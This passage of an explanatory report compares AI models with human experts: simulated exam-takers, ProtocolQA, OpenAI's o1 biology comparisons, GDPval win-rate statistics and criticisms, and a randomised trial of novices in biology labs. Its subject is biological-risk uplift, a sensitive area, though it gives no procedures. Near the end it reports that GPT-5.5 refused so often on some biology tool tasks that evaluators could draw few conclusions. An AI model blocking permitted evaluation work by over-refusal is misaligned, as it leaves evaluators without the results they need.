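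*Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) examines a closely related question, whether language models can replace the students who try out new exam questions. In one example, the typical error in estimated difficulty was 1.90 on questions whose real difficulties ranged only from −2 to 2. With that error, a question that half of the students would answer correctly could look like one that 13% or 87% would. The paper also reports that models' answers vary less than people's, which makes questions look closer in difficulty than they are. Stronger models do not necessarily solve the problem, since earlier research found that smaller ones sometimes match people better.

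These studies are about individual questions, mostly from school exams and mathematics. Some of the disagreement would cancel out over a whole test, just as judges' errors do. But it would not cancel out if people found an entire type of question, such as questions about images, easier than models did.

The two versions of ProtocolQA are a more encouraging example. Removing the multiple-choice options lowered the experts' and o1-preview's scores by fairly similar amounts on the log-odds scale, 1.6 units for the experts and at least 1.8 for o1-preview, although different experts took each version.

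The number and variety of models also matter. *The biggest equating study in the world ever* tested equating methods on samples of 50 to 2,000 people, using data from 1,000 real exams. The ProtocolQA example used two or three models. Adding more models from the same developer may not help much. When *RIDE* used only 11 models from the Qwen family, the estimated difficulties correlated poorly with human ratings and even with the overall share of correct answers. A more reliable link would use models from several developers, with some scoring above the experts on the first test and some below.

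## Side-by-side comparisons and trials of real assistance

Experts can help evaluate a model without taking its benchmark. They can compare a piece of the model's work with a colleague's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one. This method suits long pieces of work with no single right answer. Researchers can also run an uplift trial, giving the model to a randomly chosen half of the participants and measuring how much more that half achieves than the other half. Unlike a benchmark score, a trial measures what people achieve with the model's help.

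### OpenAI's comparison of 2024

In December 2024, OpenAI reported that 46 biologists had compared thousands of pairs of long answers to questions about biological risk. One answer in each pair came from a model and the other from an expert. The biologists judged the version of o1 without safety training to be more accurate in 75% of pairs, easier to understand in 69%, and to describe a procedure that would be easier to carry out in a laboratory in 80%. OpenAI gave no overall figures for the safety-trained version, which consistently refused some of the questions.

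The expert answers were better than average because OpenAI picked each one at random from the three top-scoring responses to the question. Experts with internet access had written the responses for an earlier test of GPT-4o. o1 would probably have won more often against a typical expert's answer.

But the judges only read the answers and nobody carried out the procedures, so the 80% reflects how easy the procedures looked to a biologist. Since o1 scored below the median scientist on the written version of ProtocolQA, a model can apparently write a clearer procedure than an expert and still be worse at finding the fault in one.

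### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) extended side-by-side grading to office work. This OpenAI benchmark covers nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. In each sector, the researchers chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. The 44 occupations range from industrial engineers to concierges.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. The full set has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI published 220. Half of the published tasks would take a professional five hours or more, according to the professionals' own estimates.

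Other people from the same occupation then ranked the unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, so grading one model would cost about $200,000 at an assumed $100 an hour.

The best model at launch was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, whose work won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. The professionals won the other 52.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0%, and the older GPT-4o had 12.5%. Patwardhan and colleagues also write that models matched or beat experts in "just over half the tasks", which does not fit the 47.6% figure.

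Models have since moved well ahead on this measure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 Pro, a version meant for harder work, scored 82.3%. If OpenAI used the same 220 tasks, each figure has a margin of error of up to about 5 points, so GPT-5.5 Pro may not be worse than GPT-5.5.

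OpenAI's September result tables for GPT-6 Astra did not include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Astra on its own adaptation of the GDPval tasks and rated it about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two, but it doesn't show how often either model would beat a professional.

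### What a 50% win rate means

A win rate ignores how much better or worse each piece of work is, so a model with a 50% win rate against experts may not be as good as they are. In the hypothetical example below, an expert earns 80 marks out of 100 on each of ten tasks, and the graders always recognise the better piece of work.

| Model's marks | Average mark | Win rate against the expert |
|---|---|---|
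| 82 on five tasks, 20 on five | 51 | 50% |
| 95 on five tasks, 78 on five | 86.5 | 50% |
| 79 on all ten | 79 | 0% |
| 81 on all ten | 81 | 100% |

A model with a 50% win rate could be useless half the time or better than the expert overall. Raising a model's score on every task from one mark below the expert's to one mark above can move its win rate from 0% to 100%.

Counting ties as successes also makes the model look better relative to the expert than it is. Suppose a model and an expert each answer 60% of a test's questions correctly, and whether one is right doesn't depend on whether the other is. The model then does better on 24% of the questions, the expert does better on 24%, and they tie on 52%. Their scores are equal, but the model "wins or ties" on 76% of the questions.

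GPT-5.5's result is high enough that it holds despite this objection. The professionals won only 15.1% of the comparisons, so the model won more often than they did unless about 70% or more were ties. That many ties is unlikely when graders compare long, detailed work.

Disagreement between graders has a different effect and pulls win rates towards 50%. On GDPval, graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. Leaving ties aside, if each grader independently recognises the better piece of work with probability r, two graders agree with probability

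r² + (1 − r)²

For two graders to agree 71% of the time, r, the chance that a grader picks the better work, must be about 0.82. A model whose work was always better would then win only 82% of comparisons, and one whose work was always worse would still win 18%. GPT-4o's 12.5% is below 18%, probably because clearly worse work is easier to recognise, and Patwardhan and colleagues found more agreement on weaker models. GPT-5.5's 84.9% may therefore be close to the highest result this method can give, which would make further progress hard to measure.

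### Criticisms of GDPval

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are neater than most office work. The request contains all the necessary context, the model gets one attempt, and it never has to talk to a colleague or use a company's own software. When they shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out some of the context, GPT-5 did worse. Professionals rated 89% of the published tasks as about as clearly specified as real ones, but clear instructions are only part of a realistic task, and these ratings don't address the lack of colleagues and company software.

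The grading was also not completely blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders who recognised a model's work might have marked it up or down depending on their opinion of AI, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

Graders may also give too much weight to appearance. Claude Opus 4.1 had a higher win rate than GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more accurate and Claude was particularly good at formatting and layout. Telling GPT-5 to check its work thoroughly, mainly for formatting faults, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. However, clients also care about how a document looks, and Claude lost most often because it failed to follow instructions.

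A more serious problem is that these comparisons count a narrow loss the same as a dangerous mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to examine the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost. These professionals rated about 29% of the failures as bad or catastrophic, with about 3% of all failures rated catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so up to about 2% of all its work was catastrophic. The study gives no equivalent figure for the professionals' work that GPT-5 was compared with.

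Patwardhan and colleagues also used the win rates to estimate how much time a model could save. Their estimates show that a model can be very fast on its own and still save its user little time. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the professionals. If a professional has to check the model's work and redo any that isn't good enough, the estimated gain falls to 1.12 times, or about 11% less time. With GPT-4o, the work would take about 15% longer than without a model. These are calculations, not measurements of people at work, and newer models with higher win rates should save more time.

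### A laboratory trial with novices

The simplest way to find out whether a model helps is to ask its users. In 2024, OpenAI gave six biologists access to o1 for a week while they answered long questions, and all six found it significantly useful. But people can be wrong about what helped them, and the trial had no comparison group to show how well the biologists would have done without o1.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. Luca Righetti, who had questioned OpenAI's conclusions about o1-preview, was one of the senior authors.

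Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Before the assignment, everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models. The participants then worked alone in a real laboratory, without instructions from staff, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks were pipetting, growing cells, molecular cloning, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

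The main outcome was completion of a core sequence of cell culture, cloning and virus production. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher success rate.

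Other results were more favourable to the models:

- In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session.
- The model group completed the cell culture task about six days sooner on average.
- A larger share of the model group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks.

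Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This range includes 1, which would mean no effect, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less confidence than one planned in advance.

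### Good answers and practical ability

Hong and colleagues chose language models partly for their high scores on ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Participants could consult one of these models, o3, which had answered virology questions better than most specialists. Nearly 95% of these participants still failed to complete the core sequence.

A model that beats an expert baseline answers the benchmark's questions better than the experts did, but it may not be able to do the work. It may also be unable to teach someone else to do it, because a learner has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice.

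In the trial's cloning task, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may partly explain the result. The model group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often. Novices may also have been unable to recognise bad advice that an expert would have rejected.

Some skills are probably easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image to a model. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

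Novices gain much more from models when the task takes place entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology benchmarks from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. Accuracy with models was about 3.4 times as high as without them, which is above the upper end of the range for a typical task in the laboratory trial. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the comparison is rough. On a benchmark of long written answers about virology, novices with models did no better than those without.

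A model's own results can also be less clear when it has to carry out a task. When SecureBio assessed a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored nearly every expert on all four question-based tests, although many of the experts answered only some of the questions. Its scores included 56.2% on a molecular biology test and 64.7% on one about human pathogens.

SecureBio's results were less conclusive on agentic tests, where the model has to use software to complete a biological task. On a set of three such tasks, GPT-5.5 did better than the median expert but did not beat the best existing models, and it sometimes made simple mistakes such as indentation errors in its code. On a second set of nine tasks involving specialised biological AI tools, it refused so often that SecureBio could draw few conclusions, and SecureBio had expert results for only three of the nine.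 These results are much weaker evidence that the model was better than experts at carrying out the tasks, though they don't show that it was worse.

### How much the trial can rule out

The laboratory trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core sequence. The actual rates were far lower, which left few successes to compare. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

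A standard trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 400 people in each group. If they attended as many sessions as the original participants, their pay alone would be about $3 million, assuming $25 an hour.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, nevertheless argue that researchers should pay more attention to how well people and AI systems work together. They suggest screening with cheap tests of the model alone and saving trials with participants mainly for systems close to release. They also argue that testing a model alone would greatly underestimate the risk of misuse. In Hong and colleagues' study, however, the models' benchmark scores suggested a larger benefit than novices got. Which error is more likely probably depends on the user, because experts can correct model mistakes that novices often can't.

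The trial's models are also out of date. GPT-5.5 has since outscored o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Newer models might help novices considerably more if the main obstacle was wrong sequences and materials, because a better model could avoid those errors. If the main obstacle was handling cells and equipment, higher scores on written questions would make less difference. There seems to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models that could settle this.
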